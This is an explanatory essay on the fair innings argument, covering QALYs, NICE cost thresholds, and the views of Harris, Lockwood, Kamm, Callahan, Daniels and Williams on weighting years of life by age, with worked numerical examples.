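# The fair innings argument: whether a year of life should count for more when the person is young, and what that implies for future lives and the timing of advanced AI

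## Life-years, quality weights and the question of age

According to the fair innings argument, everyone has a claim to a normal span of healthy life, and people who have not yet had that span should have priority over people who have. The name comes from cricket, where an innings is a turn at batting. *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000) credits the philosopher John Harris with naming the idea and first treating it formally, in 1985. The health economist Alan Williams later turned it into numerical weights on health gains. The narrower question underlying both versions is whether a year of life should count for more when the person who gets it is young.

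The question also arises outside hospitals, in rules on air pollution and road safety and in decisions about how soon to deploy a powerful technology such as advanced AI. Any policy that trades deaths now against deaths later affects people of different ages, so policymakers need some view of how to weigh their years of life against each other.

### Comparing benefits under a fixed budget

A health service with a fixed budget cannot pay for every treatment that would help someone, so it has to compare what different groups of patients would gain. The comparison is sometimes crude. *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources* (Asamani, Alugsi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Ghana's social health insurance, which left out dialysis for chronic kidney disease on the grounds that few people in the country need it.

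England has a more elaborate procedure. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. It has made more than 1,500 recommendations since March 2000, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. According to NICE's manual, its task is to maximise health gains from a fixed NHS budget, which it does not set. To do this, it needs a single unit for measuring both three extra months for a cancer patient and a year without pain for someone with arthritis.

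The unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. A life-year is one year of life lived by one person. QALYs are life-years multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. States that people judge worse than death get negative weights. One year in full health equals one QALY, as do two years at a weight of 0.5.

Patients describe their condition on a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, under five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on how the general public rates such conditions then converts the answers into a single number, the quality weight. One way to obtain the public's ratings is the time trade-off. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, asked people to imagine living in some imperfect state of health until the age of 50,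 and then to say how long a life in full health would be equally good. Someone who answers 40 years has given the state a weight of 40/50, or 0.8.

People disagree widely in this exercise. The worst of Oliver's five states combined severe anxiety or depression with severe trouble in everyday activities, some pain, and some difficulty walking and washing. Its median weight was 0.58, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 1. His respondents were a few dozen postgraduates and university staff, so the median is not a reliable estimate, but the spread illustrates that a health weight summarises conflicting judgements.

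POST gives the invented example of Helen, who is 55 and has a long-term illness that makes walking, washing and housework hard and leaves her in persistent pain. Her health weight is 0.61. Without treatment she will live three more years, or 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. With a new treatment her weight rises to 0.97 and she lives five years, or 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 QALYs. The treatment adds 3.02 QALYs, of which 1.08 come from better health during the three years she would have lived anyway (0.36 × 3) and 1.94 from the two added years (0.97 × 2).

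Adding up years in this way rests on two assumptions, and NICE asks for evidence where either fails. The first is that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health however much life remains, so someone who would give up two years out of ten would also give up four out of twenty. The second is that the value of a year in a given state of health does not depend on the states before or after it. The second assumption bears on the question of age, because anyone swayed by the fact that a patient has already had seventy good years is letting the past affect what further years are worth.

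To decide whether to recommend a treatment, NICE divides its extra cost by the extra QALYs it provides. Since April 2026, in standard appraisals of medicines, NICE has compared the result with a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Helen's treatment, which adds 3.02 QALYs, would reach the lower figure if it cost the NHS £75,500 more than existing care, and the upper figure if it cost £105,700 more. The limit exists to protect other patients, because, according to POST, some researchers warn that too high a threshold would make them lose more health than the new treatments bring.

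A related unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), is a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Analysts use it mostly in global health, to measure the burden of disease and estimate how much of that burden a programme would remove.

### How a rule without ages favours the young

QALY maximisation means choosing the option that yields the most QALYs, counting each QALY equally no matter who receives it. NICE starts from a similar rule in its manual's standard analysis, which gives an additional QALY the same weight regardless of who receives it, "except in specific circumstances".

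Maximising QALYs makes no reference to age, but it usually favours the young when lives are at stake. Suppose that an infection will kill two people and there is only enough medicine for one. If cured, a woman of 30 can expect 50 more healthy years and a man of 70 can expect 15, so a QALY maximiser treats the woman. In practice, NICE discounts future health at 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the woman's advantage from more than three to one to about two to one because more of her extra years are in the distant future. Quality weights tend to widen her advantage, because average health declines with age and a year that the medicine adds at 85 will usually have a weight below 1.

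Much the same is true of treatments that relieve symptoms without prolonging life. A permanent cure for back pain yields more QALYs in someone with fifty years left to live than in someone much older, but a cure that lasts only a year yields as many in the old as in the young, provided that both live out the year.

Harris, among others, has attacked this pattern as discrimination against the old, and some writers call it "utilitarian ageism". Tsuchiya adds that the criticism properly applies to the rule of maximising, since one can measure benefits in QALYs and then distribute them on some other principle. The rule also favours the young only because they usually have more years to gain. If the 30-year-old woman had a second, untreatable disease that would kill her in five years, under the same rule the medicine would go to the man of 70.

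### Ten years at twenty or at seventy

A case that isolates age must therefore hold the gains equal. The philosopher Greg Bognar described such a case in 2015, and *Fair Innings* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2025) starts from it. A doctor has one indivisible dose of a life-saving drug and two patients, one aged 20 and the other 70. Whoever gets the drug will live ten more years in perfect health and then die, while the other will die soon. The patients do not differ in any other way that matters.

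If the 20-year-old gets the drug, the two patients die at 30 and 70. If the 70-year-old gets it, they die at 20 and 80. Either way, the drug yields ten QALYs and the two lives add up to 100 years. Discounting does not break the tie, because either patient would live the extra ten years over the same period. QALY maximisation therefore gives no reason to prefer either patient, but many people do have a preference. On Bognar's fairness argument, the drug should go to the 20-year-old, because the 70-year-old has already had fifty more years of life.

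Real patients of 20 and 70 rarely have the same prognosis, which is one reason everyday cases are poor guides to whether age itself should count. The younger patient nearly always has more to gain, so someone who feels sure that she should come first may be responding only to the larger gain.

### Three ways in which age could matter

In QALY maximisation, a patient's age matters only as a rough guide to life expectancy, and so to the number of years the patient stands to gain. Better information about the patient's prognosis would make age redundant.

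Age can also matter because of when a year falls within a life. A case with only one person isolates this effect. Suppose a woman is certain to live to 80 and can be free of a year's illness either at 25 or at 75. She has the same number of healthy years either way, so anyone who prefers the earlier relief must think that a year at 25 is worth more than a year at 75. It might be worth more to her, or to the people who depend on her. The first DALYs multiplied each life-year by an age weight, which depended on the age at which the year was lived. Tsuchiya explains the rationale, which is that adults in their middle years support children and the old.

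The last consideration is how much life a person gets in total. Testing for it requires comparing two people of the same age. Suppose two patients are 40, one healthy until last month and the other seriously ill since childhood, and a treatment would give either of them five good years. They would gain equally and would live the extra years at the same ages. Anyone who favours the patient who has been ill since childhood must therefore be doing so because she has had less healthy life. This is the fair innings concern itself, and strictly speaking it is not about age. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* traces it to the patient's expected age at death, because those who will die young without treatment will have had less life than others and so have a greater need for more.

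Bognar's case equalizes only the years gained. The 20-year-old would live her extra decade in her twenties and would also have the shorter life, so someone might give her the drug because they think youthful years are worth more or because she has had so few years. These reasons lead to different policies, because an age weight is the same for every 25-year-old, while a weight on lifetime health depends on how healthy each has been.

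Disputes about age and health care often confuse these considerations. Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw, in *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health*, had to separate three kinds of ageism, based on health maximisation, productivity and fair innings, before they could sort the existing surveys. In a typical dispute, a critic complains that QALYs disadvantage the old, and a defender answers that the old have had their turn. The complaint is about years gained, but the answer is about lifetime totals, so it does not defend QALY maximisation, which would still save an older patient who has had his turn if he stood to gain more. Tsuchiya compared six proposals for giving priority to the younger patient. Under all six, she gets the treatment when the gains are equal, but for different reasons. When the older patient would gain more, she still gets it under some proposals, while under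 others priority switches to him at some point.

### The moral views at issue

A utilitarian prefers the largest total well-being, however it is shared out. If well-being is simply years in good health, a utilitarian has no preference between Bognar's patients. An egalitarian objects to inequality itself. If the 20-year-old gets the drug, the patients die at 30 and 70, a gap of 40 years. If the other patient gets it, they die at 20 and 80, a gap of 60 years. An egalitarian about length of life therefore gives the drug to the 20-year-old.

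A prioritarian reaches the same verdict without caring about gaps between people. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". On this view, ten more years do more good for someone who has had 20 than for someone who has had 70. Davies (2015) writes in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims* that when two patients would benefit equally, a prioritarian prefers the one who has benefited less overall.

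Threshold views, also called sufficiency views, hold that what matters is for each person to have enough. If 70 years of life is enough, the older patient in Bognar's case has already reached the threshold, and the 20-year-old will fall short with or without the drug. A threshold view that counts only how many people reach 70 therefore gives no reason to prefer either patient. One that also counts how far short people fall favours treating the 20-year-old.

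All this assumes that we should compare whole lives, but one can deny that. McKerlie contrasts a "complete lives view" of equality, on which inequality at some moment need not be unjust if it evens out over people's lives, with a "simultaneous segments view", on which the inequalities at each time are what count. The 70-year-old is far better off than the 20-year-old over their whole lives, but when the doctor has to decide, both are about to die, and the older one may be the worse off if he also has bad knees and few surviving friends. The fair innings argument depends on the whole-life view, or something near it, so anyone who rejects that view needs another reason for putting the young first.

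A person-affecting view imposes a different kind of restriction, on whose interests count. The form relevant to questions of timing counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bognar's two patients are both alive, so the view does not affect the choice between them. It matters when a policy would help some people alive today at the expense of people not yet born, or the reverse.

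## The moral arguments for putting the young first

### Harris's threshold

In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) began with two patients competing for one place on a dialysis programme. One is a friendless widower of 70, and the other is a mother of 40 with three young children, a husband and a career. Harris expected many people to choose the mother, and asked whether they could justify it.

He first built a case against choosing by age, which he called the anti-ageist argument:

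1. People who want to go on living all value the rest of their lives, and value it equally, however long it turns out to be.
2. Cutting a life short is wrong because it frustrates the person's wish to live.
3. Therefore, two people who want equally strongly to live would suffer the same injustice by dying, and neither age nor life expectancy is a reason to choose between them.

The fair course is then to draw lots. Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, with time to rescue only some of them, and it would seem invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first". He also imagines a cancer patient with six months to live, whom rescuers leave behind after an accident because he has so little time left. The patient has already lost most of his future to cancer, and because of that he loses his last six months too.

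This argument has more trouble with cases where one patient would gain much more time than another. If dialysis would give one patient six months and another ten years, many people would treat the second, even if both wanted to live just as much. Harris admits that such cases are an embarrassment, but he replies that adding up life-years has odd results too. A drug that gives 1,000 people ten years each yields 120,000 months of life, so anyone who maximises life-years must prefer a drug that gives 121,000 people one month each.

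He then allowed an exception to drawing lots, and this is the original fair innings argument:

1. Some span of years, say 70, is a reasonable share of life.
2. People who die before 70 miss out on a fair share, while people who live past it have had theirs, and any further years are a bonus.
3. Therefore, everyone should have an equal chance of reaching 70, and when a service cannot save everyone, people who have passed 70 should give way to people who have not.

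A fair innings threshold still means tossing a coin between patients of 30 and 40, since neither has reached it. But the 30-year-old can object that her rival has already had ten more years than she has, and that 40 years seems a much more reasonable span to someone who is 30. If her complaint is valid, so is a 20-year-old's against her, and repeating the argument pushes the threshold towards zero.

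Harris considers a reply he credits to Tom Sorrel. Suppose most people need seven minutes to run a mile. Giving one runner four minutes and another three does not treat the first more fairly, because neither has a realistic chance of finishing. Likewise, if a full life takes about 70 years, someone who gets 40 years has had no fairer an innings than someone who gets 30. Harris thinks the analogy only partly holds, because people value the distance they cover as well as finishing.

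Harris eventually settled for a looser rule. If reasonable people would all agree that one patient is nearing old age and the other is not, the younger should live. In every other case the anti-ageist argument applies and the choice should be arbitrary. This permits choosing a 30-year-old over a 65-year-old, but not over a 40-year-old. Harris called even this rule a counsel of despair, for use only when it is impossible to save everyone.

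The strict version, like any view that counts only how many people reach 70, gives no clear reason to prefer the 20-year-old of Bognar's two patients. Under the loose version, she gets the drug because the other patient is already old.

Harris continued to oppose using QALYs to choose between patients. Lockwood's *Quality of Life and Resource Allocation* (1988) describes a dispute at a British Medical Association meeting in April 1986 about two people who need the same life-saving treatment, one young and fit, the other older and arthritic. The economist Alan Maynard defended treating the younger patient, as QALYs imply. Harris called that indefensible discrimination and proposed a lottery.

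### Unfairness between whole lives

Some advocates of counting life-years have claimed that it is fair as well as efficient. Lockwood and Harris both discuss Donald Gould, a doctor who proposed in 1975 to set health budgets by the years of life lost before 70. In his example, Denmark had 50,000 deaths a year, but he counted only the 20,000 between the ages of 1 and 70, which represented a loss of 264,000 life-years. Gould would have spent nothing on prolonging the life of a sick man of 82. Lockwood could not see why justice required this. Harris pointed out that the arithmetic does not reliably favour the young either. If Denmark had 265,000 people in their seventies, a procedure that gave each of them one more year would add more life-years than Denmark lost annually by Gould's count.

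Lockwood's own case for the young is about fairness between whole lives:

1. Years of life are a good, and it matters how evenly people share them over their whole lives.
2. If the older of two dying patients gets the treatment, the person who has already had more years gets more still, and the younger gets nothing beyond the few she has had.
3. Therefore, when other things are equal, treating the older patient is unfair to the younger.

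Lockwood's reasoning has no threshold age, so it supports a 30-year-old's claim to priority over a 40-year-old, which Harris treated as a difficulty. The unfairness of favouring the older person is smaller when the two are close in age, so a small difference in prognosis could outweigh it.

The fair innings argument's weak point is its assumption that years measure how much a person has had. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, compares a young man who has already used 350 units of society's resources with a much older woman who has lived a hard life on 200. Although she has lived longer, in another sense she has had less life. Davies goes further and rejects the standard egalitarian defences of favouring the young, even while granting that equality matters only between whole lives.

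One reply is to count more than years lived. Williams (1999), in *Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity*, adds health-related quality of life, which would help the woman if her hardship was illness but not if it was poverty. Going beyond health is difficult. Huesch (2012), in *One and done?*, quotes Rivlin, a critic of age rationing, who argues that nobody can speak of a fair share without knowing how much there is to share, among how many people, and whether they have any claim to it. Huesch, writing about repeat organ transplants, answers that we shouldn't ignore what is easy to count just because we can't count everything a patient has received. That is a fair defence of using age, but only as a rough measure that will sometimes put the wrong patient first.

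Aiming at equality also has a problem. If unequal lifespans are bad in themselves, it is in one respect better for a woman of 90 to die sooner, even if nobody gains from her death. Wagland attributes this reading to Oliver Leaman and finds it implausible. Prioritarians avoid the problem because they do not object to inequality in itself.

The philosopher Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), made the relevant quantity more exact by asking how much life each patient will have had if nobody helps. The less life a patient will have had, the greater the need, which Kamm distinguishes from urgency. Suppose a man of 60 will die this month without a new liver, and a woman of 25 will die in two years without one. His case is more urgent, but she needs the liver more, because without it she will have had 27 years and he will have had 60.

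Doctors might reply that they can treat him now and her later. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel draw on Kamm's work to answer that this assumes the shortage is temporary. If livers are always scarce, saving her later means using a liver that somebody else needs. The paper also accepts a limit on giving priority to need. Where the worst-off patient would gain very little and a better-off one a great deal, it is often right to help the better-off one. A 20-year-old who would gain three weeks does not automatically come before a 50-year-old who would gain thirty years.

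### Callahan's natural lifespan

Daniel Callahan defended a much firmer limit in *Setting Limits* (1987). He argued that there is a natural lifespan, long enough to realise most of life's possibilities, and that people who have lived it have had their fair share of resources. Callahan concluded, in a passage that Wagland quotes, that medical care after that point should "no longer be orientated to resisting death" and should only relieve suffering. He thought the old should accept this so that the young have the best chance of becoming old.

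Harris would deny old people treatment only when someone else's life is at stake. Callahan's limit, as Persad and colleagues describe it, is based on natural human capacities, and people should accept it even when nothing is scarce. If an 85-year-old needed a ventilator and the hospital had one to spare, Harris would have the doctors use it, while Callahan's principle, taken literally, would require them to leave it idle.

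Fairness to the young cannot explain that result, since no young person gains from it. Callahan needs the further claim that medicine should not try to extend life beyond its natural span, and an 85-year-old who is enjoying life has little reason to accept it. A defender could limit the argument to cases of scarcity and point out that a costly treatment nearly always uses money that could help someone younger. The limit would then depend on the budget rather than on the natural lifespan. Wagland adds that Callahan's two grounds can lead to different conclusions, because someone who has rarely seen a doctor may complete a natural lifespan with much of her fair share of resources unused.

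### Daniels's prudent planner

The philosopher Norman Daniels arrived at a similar policy without claiming that late life is worth less. *Am I my parents' keeper?* (Daniels, 1988) presents care for the old as a problem of prudent allocation across the stages of a life, reasoning he had already worked through in *Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels, 1983). He notes that in 1977 people over 65 made up 10.8 per cent of the US population and incurred 29 per cent of spending on personal medical services. That looks like a transfer from the young to the old in any one year, but over fifty years it looks more like saving, because those who pay in while young draw on the scheme when they are old.

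His argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone ages, so a lasting health scheme divides care between the stages of each person's life.
2. A fair division is one that a prudent person would choose for her own life, budgeting once and for all without knowing how her health, wealth and family would turn out.
3. She might reserve costly life-extending treatment for her younger years, to improve her chance of a normal lifespan, and spend what she saves on support services in old age.
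4. Therefore, where the facts make that choice prudent, a health service can ration by age without injustice.

Daniels compares two schemes. Under scheme A, nobody over 70 can have dialysis, heart bypass surgery or certain other expensive treatments, which leaves enough money to develop all of them for everyone else. Scheme B ignores age and allocates treatment by medical need, but there is only enough money to provide one of the treatments, or to ration several by lottery. Fewer people reach old age under scheme B, although it looks less biased. A planner who must live her whole life under one of the schemes could therefore sensibly choose A.

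According to McKerlie, this is the most influential theory of justice between age groups, and Jecker (2013) found in *Justice Between Age Groups* that it still dominated scholarly debate despite important objections. One difficulty is that a planner at 30 may care too little about herself at 80, and some philosophers deny that rationality requires equal concern for every stage of life. Her neglect of her own old age would not make it fair to neglect the old. Daniels suggests that the planner may have to choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a device associated with John Rawls that hides facts about people's own position from them. If it hides her age, she cannot favour her current stage of life.

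Even an impartial planner may have no preference for her younger self. Suppose she is equally likely to fall fatally ill at 20 or at 70, and can insure against only one of these illnesses. The insurance gives her ten more years if that illness occurs. If she insures against the illness at 20, she will die at 30 or at 70. If she insures against the one at 70, she will die at 20 or at 80. Her life expectancy is 50 years either way. She will prefer the first policy only if she cares more about avoiding a very short life than about gaining a very long one, which is close to what the fair innings argument was supposed to establish. Daniels's argument is stronger where rationing by age frees money for more treatment overall, as in scheme A.

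### If everyone ages, is it discrimination?

Daniels's approach is the usual answer to the charge of ageism. A hospital that put white patients first would help some people throughout their lives at the expense of others, whereas one that puts patients of 25 before patients of 65 gives each person priority when young and withholds it when old. Persad and colleagues point out that everyone who is now 65 was once 25. They would call it ageist to treat older patients worse because of stereotypes, but not to give them lower priority because they have already had more years.

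The reply works best for a rule that has been in force for a lifetime. If a hospital introduces one today for a treatment invented last year, patients who are now 75 lose access to the treatment without having had priority for it at 25. Phasing the rule in would spare them but would delay its benefits for the young. Daniels treats equity between birth cohorts as a separate problem, partly because economic and population growth change how well successive cohorts fare under the same rules. Introducing a new rule is a much less serious problem for Lockwood and Kamm. A 75-year-old has had fifty more years than a 25-year-old however the hospital has treated them, so the case for the 25-year-old does not depend on both patients getting priority when young.

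People who die young do not take turns either. This hardly matters if a rule only withholds treatment from the old, since those who die young escape the restriction and have the shortest lives anyway. But Daniels's planner also moves resources into old age, and someone who dies at 45 has paid for support she will never use. One could answer that she was insured against a long life, as with a pension. That is less persuasive if she belongs to a group whose members usually die early, because they will regularly pay for other people's old age.

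Taking turns does not make every age rule acceptable. A law that took away the vote at 70 would treat everyone alike over a full lifetime, yet Daniels himself considers such a law morally objectionable. The philosopher Geoffrey Cupit, whose argument Wagland describes, says it is unjust because it fails to respect a person's equal status throughout life. Daniels's approach offers a way to distinguish the vote from dialysis, because losing the vote at 70 brings a person no benefit earlier in life, while forgoing dialysis at 75 may make it available at 40.

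### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their complete lives system. It gives weight to youth, prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries to choose between roughly equal candidates. In public health emergencies it also gives priority to people needed to save others, such as workers who make vaccines. They designed it for persistently scarce life-saving resources, such as organs, and think it would be premature to apply it to health care as a whole.

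The complete lives system gives people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, and gives the very young as well as the old a lower chance. If it ranked people only by how little life they had had, newborns would come first. Persad and colleagues write that the death of a woman of 20 is intuitively worse than that of a two-month-old girl, although the baby has had less life. Their first main reason is that adolescents have received years of education and parental care, which will be wasted if they die. The second is that adolescents have developed personalities and formed long-term plans that need a complete life to fulfil, while infants have not. To avoid favouring rich families, the system counts the investment a person of a given age should have received, so a poor adolescent ranks equally with a wealthy one.

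This exposes the system to the charge that it discriminates against children. A baby is not to blame for having received little investment, and she is the worst off of all under the priority principle that Persad and colleagues invoke against the old. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, also object that claims of this kind do not distinguish a loss to the person who dies from a loss to others. Wasted schooling and parental care look largely like a loss to others, so the better reason for putting a 20-year-old first is unfulfilled plans, which are a loss to the person who made them.

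*Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010) replies to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, and notes that these critics also give adolescents priority over infants, though on a different basis. The dispute was therefore about the reasons for this ranking. Fairness about years already lived cannot justify it, because that favours the infant, who has lived fewer years. Giving infants lower priority needs a separate account of how bad death is for someone who has barely begun to live.

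### Thresholds and gradual weights

Two more pairs of patients show how the arguments differ. One pair are aged 30 and 40, the other 85 and 95. In each pair, a treatment would give either patient five good years.

Harris would toss a coin in both cases, since the patients of 30 and 40 have not had a fair innings and those of 85 and 95 have. Callahan's principle gives no reason to prefer the 30-year-old to the 40-year-old, and it rules out life-prolonging treatment for the patients of 85 and 95. Both arguments support a threshold. Wagland's preferred reading of fair innings also includes one, because it gives people who have not yet had some minimum length of life priority over people who have.

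Lockwood and Kamm's reasoning favours the 30-year-old and also, other things being equal, the 85-year-old. It supports a weight that falls gradually with the number of years a person will have had. Adler and colleagues use "fair innings" for any preference for the younger patient when the gains are equal, which includes this view, although Harris resisted it.

The anti-ageist argument supports neither a threshold nor a weight, and implies that doctors should draw lots in both cases. Daniels's argument could support different patterns depending on the costs. A prudent planner might, for example, choose a cut-off at 70 if the savings paid for enough treatment earlier in life. The complete lives system changes priority gradually with age. Priority rises through childhood before it falls, so it does not simply track how little life a person has had.

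Anyone who uses a gradual weight also has to decide how large it should be. Lockwood's and Kamm's reasoning explains why five years might matter more for the 30-year-old than for the 40-year-old, but it doesn't determine whether they should count for a tenth more or twice as much.

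## Williams's account: a claim to healthy years, with weights attached

Alan Williams thought an agency could find the size of the weight by asking people how much average health they would give up for a more equal spread of it. Their answer would show how much more a year should count for someone who will otherwise have few. He set out the idea in *Intergenerational Equity* (Williams, 1997), which combined Harris's argument with the economist's aim of getting as much health as possible from a budget.

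Williams was generally considered the leading health economist in Britain, and was a strong advocate of the QALY. He was also an egalitarian. Sugden (2007), in *Alan Harold Williams*, recalls that Williams's wartime childhood had made rationing "benignly synonymous with distributing scarce resources equitably".

Williams moved beyond QALY maximisation in response to an objection of Harris's, known as double jeopardy. Oliver illustrates it with two men who need the only available liver, one of them blind from birth. Suppose both are 40, the transplant would give either of them 20 more years, and a year of blindness has a health weight of 0.8. The blind man would gain 16 QALYs and the sighted man 20, so a QALY maximiser treats the sighted man. The blind man, already disadvantaged by his blindness, is then denied the transplant because of it. But he has had only 32 QALYs so far, compared with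 the sighted man's 40, and Williams wanted that difference to count in the blind man's favour.

### Cheated, or living on borrowed time

Williams starts from the popular form of the claim, the biblical three score years and ten. He describes people who miss it as "cheated" and people who get more as "living on borrowed time". He lists four characteristics of this notion:

1. It concerns outcomes, and not processes or resources. A woman who dies at 30 after excellent and expensive care has missed her innings, and a man who reaches 90 without ever seeing a doctor has had his.
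2. It concerns a person's whole lifetime, and not their condition at any particular moment.
3. It reflects an aversion to inequality.
4. It is quantifiable. People already express it in numbers, and they view a death at 25 very differently from a death at 85.

Under Harris's threshold, a patient who has not had a fair innings comes before one who has, however much the older patient would gain. Williams treats aversion to inequality as a matter of degree, so he would put the older patient first if that patient's gain were large enough.

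He also thought age at death was only a first approximation, because the quality of a life matters as well as its length. So he measured the innings in quality-adjusted life expectancy, the total QALYs a person can expect over a whole life, including those already lived.

For example, two men might both be 60 with 15 years left to live. The first has had a painful illness since he was 20, with a health weight of 0.5. He has had 20 QALYs from his healthy youth and another 20 from the forty years since, and 15 more years in the same condition will bring his lifetime total to 47.5. The second has always been well and will live his remaining years at a weight of 0.8, for a total of 72. Williams's provisional figure for the innings was 61 QALYs, so the first man will fall well short of it and the second will exceed it. A threshold of seventy years would treat the two men alike, because both will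 die at 75.

### From lifetime totals to weights

Aki Tsuchiya and Paul Dolan, two economists who worked with Williams, reconstruct his method in a chapter of *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams* (Mason and Towse, 2008). His method starts by estimating how many QALYs each group in the population can expect. A life table gives the chance of surviving to each age, and the analyst multiplies each year by that chance and by the average health weight at that age, then adds up the results. For men in the UK, Williams used an expectation at birth of 66 QALYs in the two highest social classes and 57 in the two lowest.

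The next question is how much average health people would give up for equality. Suppose two groups of equal size expect 70 and 50 QALYs, an average of 60. If people think it would be just as good for everyone to have 58.3, they are willing to give up an average of 1.7 QALYs per person. That equal level is the fair innings. It therefore depends partly on people's attitudes, and a public that cares more about equality will have a lower one.

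To turn the answer into weights, Williams assumed that the value society places on a distribution of health follows a particular formula. For two groups with lifetime totals A and B, it is:

W = (½A^(−r) + ½B^(−r))^(−1/r)

The number r measures aversion to inequality. When r is −1, W is the average, and nobody would give up any health for equality. As r rises, the smaller of the two totals has more influence on the result. A coefficient of ½ for both groups means neither has a stronger claim for any other reason. Tsuchiya and Dolan would allow unequal coefficients if, for example, one group were responsible for its own poor health.

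The weight on a small gain in health then follows from how much W changes:

weight = (F / H)^(1 + r)

Here F is the fair innings and H is the lifetime total the patient can expect. In the example, an innings of 58.3 corresponds to an r of 1, so the exponent is 2. An extra QALY counts 0.69 for someone in the better-off group and 1.36, almost twice as much, for someone in the worse-off group.

F multiplies every patient's weight equally, so when two patients are compared, only the ratio of their lifetime totals and the exponent affect who comes first. F matters when a health service compares a treatment's cost with a fixed limit. If the ordinary limit were £25,000 per QALY, a treatment for patients with a weight of 0.69 could cost no more than about £17,000 per QALY.

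The weight doesn't jump at the fair innings either. It is slightly above 1 for people who will fall just short and slightly below 1 for those who will just exceed it. Williams's rule therefore has no threshold, despite the talk of cheating and borrowed time. It puts a number on the sort of gradual weight that Lockwood's reasoning supports.

Small differences in people's answers change the weights substantially. If Williams's two groups of men were equal in size, their average would be 61.5 QALYs. If the public would accept 61.3 for everyone instead, the exponent is 1, and an extra QALY for the worse-off men counts 16 per cent more than one for the better-off. If the public would accept 61.0, about four months of healthy life less, the exponent is about 3 and the extra weight rises to 55 per cent.

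The exponent also determines how far Williams's approach answers the double jeopardy objection. With an exponent of 1, the blind man and the sighted man have equal claims to the liver, because a transplant would increase each man's lifetime total by half. The blind man comes first only if the exponent is higher.

### Why the weights fall with age

A person's expected lifetime total of QALYs rises as she gets older, even if her health doesn't change, because the average no longer includes people who died younger. Suppose four people live in full health and die at 30, 60, 80 and 90. At birth their average is 65 QALYs. By the age of 40 one of them has died, and the other three average nearly 77. At 70 only two are left, and their average is 85.

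The same thing happens in an ordinary life table. The expected totals below are Williams's figures for men in the two highest social classes, as Oliver reports them. Oliver used an exponent of 1 because he found no widely accepted value for r. The last column applies an exponent of 3 to the same figures.

| Age reached | Expected lifetime QALYs | Weight, exponent 1 | Weight, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
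| 0 | 65.8 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 66.5 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 67.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 73.9 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The weights fall slowly until age 60, because few of these men die before then, and fall much faster afterwards. At an exponent of 1, a QALY for a man of 60 counts about 2 per cent less than one for a man of 20, a much weaker preference for the young than the phrase "fair innings" suggests.

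Social class makes more difference. Men in the two lowest classes can expect to reach 61 QALYs only once they have survived to 64. A labourer of 60 therefore has a larger weight than a lawyer's newborn son, and the labourer's weight stays larger until he is about 80. Tsuchiya and Dolan found it curious that Williams presented his weights as a matter of fairness between generations when they had more effect between classes.

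All this applies to patients whose prospects are typical of their group. The weights change greatly when someone is about to die. In Bognar's case of the patients aged 20 and 70, the weights depend on the total QALYs each will have without the drug. If both have been in full health so far, the totals are 20 and 70, and at an exponent of 1 the weights are 3.05 and 0.87. The younger patient gets the larger weight because she will die without treatment. Tsuchiya points out that her age alone would not give her a weight above 1, since most people of 20 will go on to have a full innings. Class matters much less here, because a dying woman of 20 from a rich family has had far less life than a dying labourer of 70.

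As the exponent approaches 1, the formula for W ranks outcomes by the product of the two lifetime totals. Giving the drug to the 20-year-old produces 30 × 70, or 2,100, while giving it to the older patient produces 20 × 80, or 1,600. The older patient would need to gain 35 years, and live to 105, for the two choices to be equally good. With an exponent of 0, which is QALY maximisation, he would get the drug if he stood to gain more than ten years.

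Strictly speaking, these are equity weights, not age weights. Each one multiplies a person's health gain by an amount that depends on how healthy their life is as a whole. Someone who becomes disabled in middle age loses many of the QALYs he expected, so his weight jumps. If the disability is stable, his weight then declines again as he gets older, but more slowly than it does for people without a disability.

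Williams still accepted that the policy would disadvantage the old as a group. In 1997 he concluded that fairness between generations requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. He repeated in 1999 that any policy of reducing inequalities in lifetime health would very probably require systematic discrimination against older people. He left it to the community to decide whether the same innings should apply to everyone or whether some people are entitled to more.

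### Whose aversion to inequality?

The formula needs a value for r, which Williams wanted to get from the public. He made the case to medical ethicists in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (Williams, 2001). He complained that ethical arguments about priorities tend to end with the remark that a balance has to be struck. This doesn't help a health agency that must account for its decisions, because the same list of principles could justify almost any decision. He argued that citizens are entitled to know how much weight the agency gave to each principle.

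He proposed a series of choices. Two groups of equal size have life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. Option A gives everyone two more years. Option B gives the worse-off group four more years and the better-off group nothing. Both options add the same number of years in total, so people who choose A evidently do not mind the inequality. People who choose B are then asked to choose again, with the worse-off group's gain under B reduced to three years and then to two. The point at which someone switches to A indicates how much they care about the inequality.

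The method has a difficulty that Williams does not mention. In the last version of option B, the worse-off group gains two years, the same as under option A, and the better-off group loses the two years it would have gained under A, so choosing B helps nobody. Williams's formula cannot represent this choice for any value of r, because W always rises when one group's health improves and the other's stays the same. An analyst would have to set these answers aside or use another formula. Even someone who accepts the three-year version and switches just before the last stage must have an exponent above 15, much higher than the exponents of 1 and 3 in the table.

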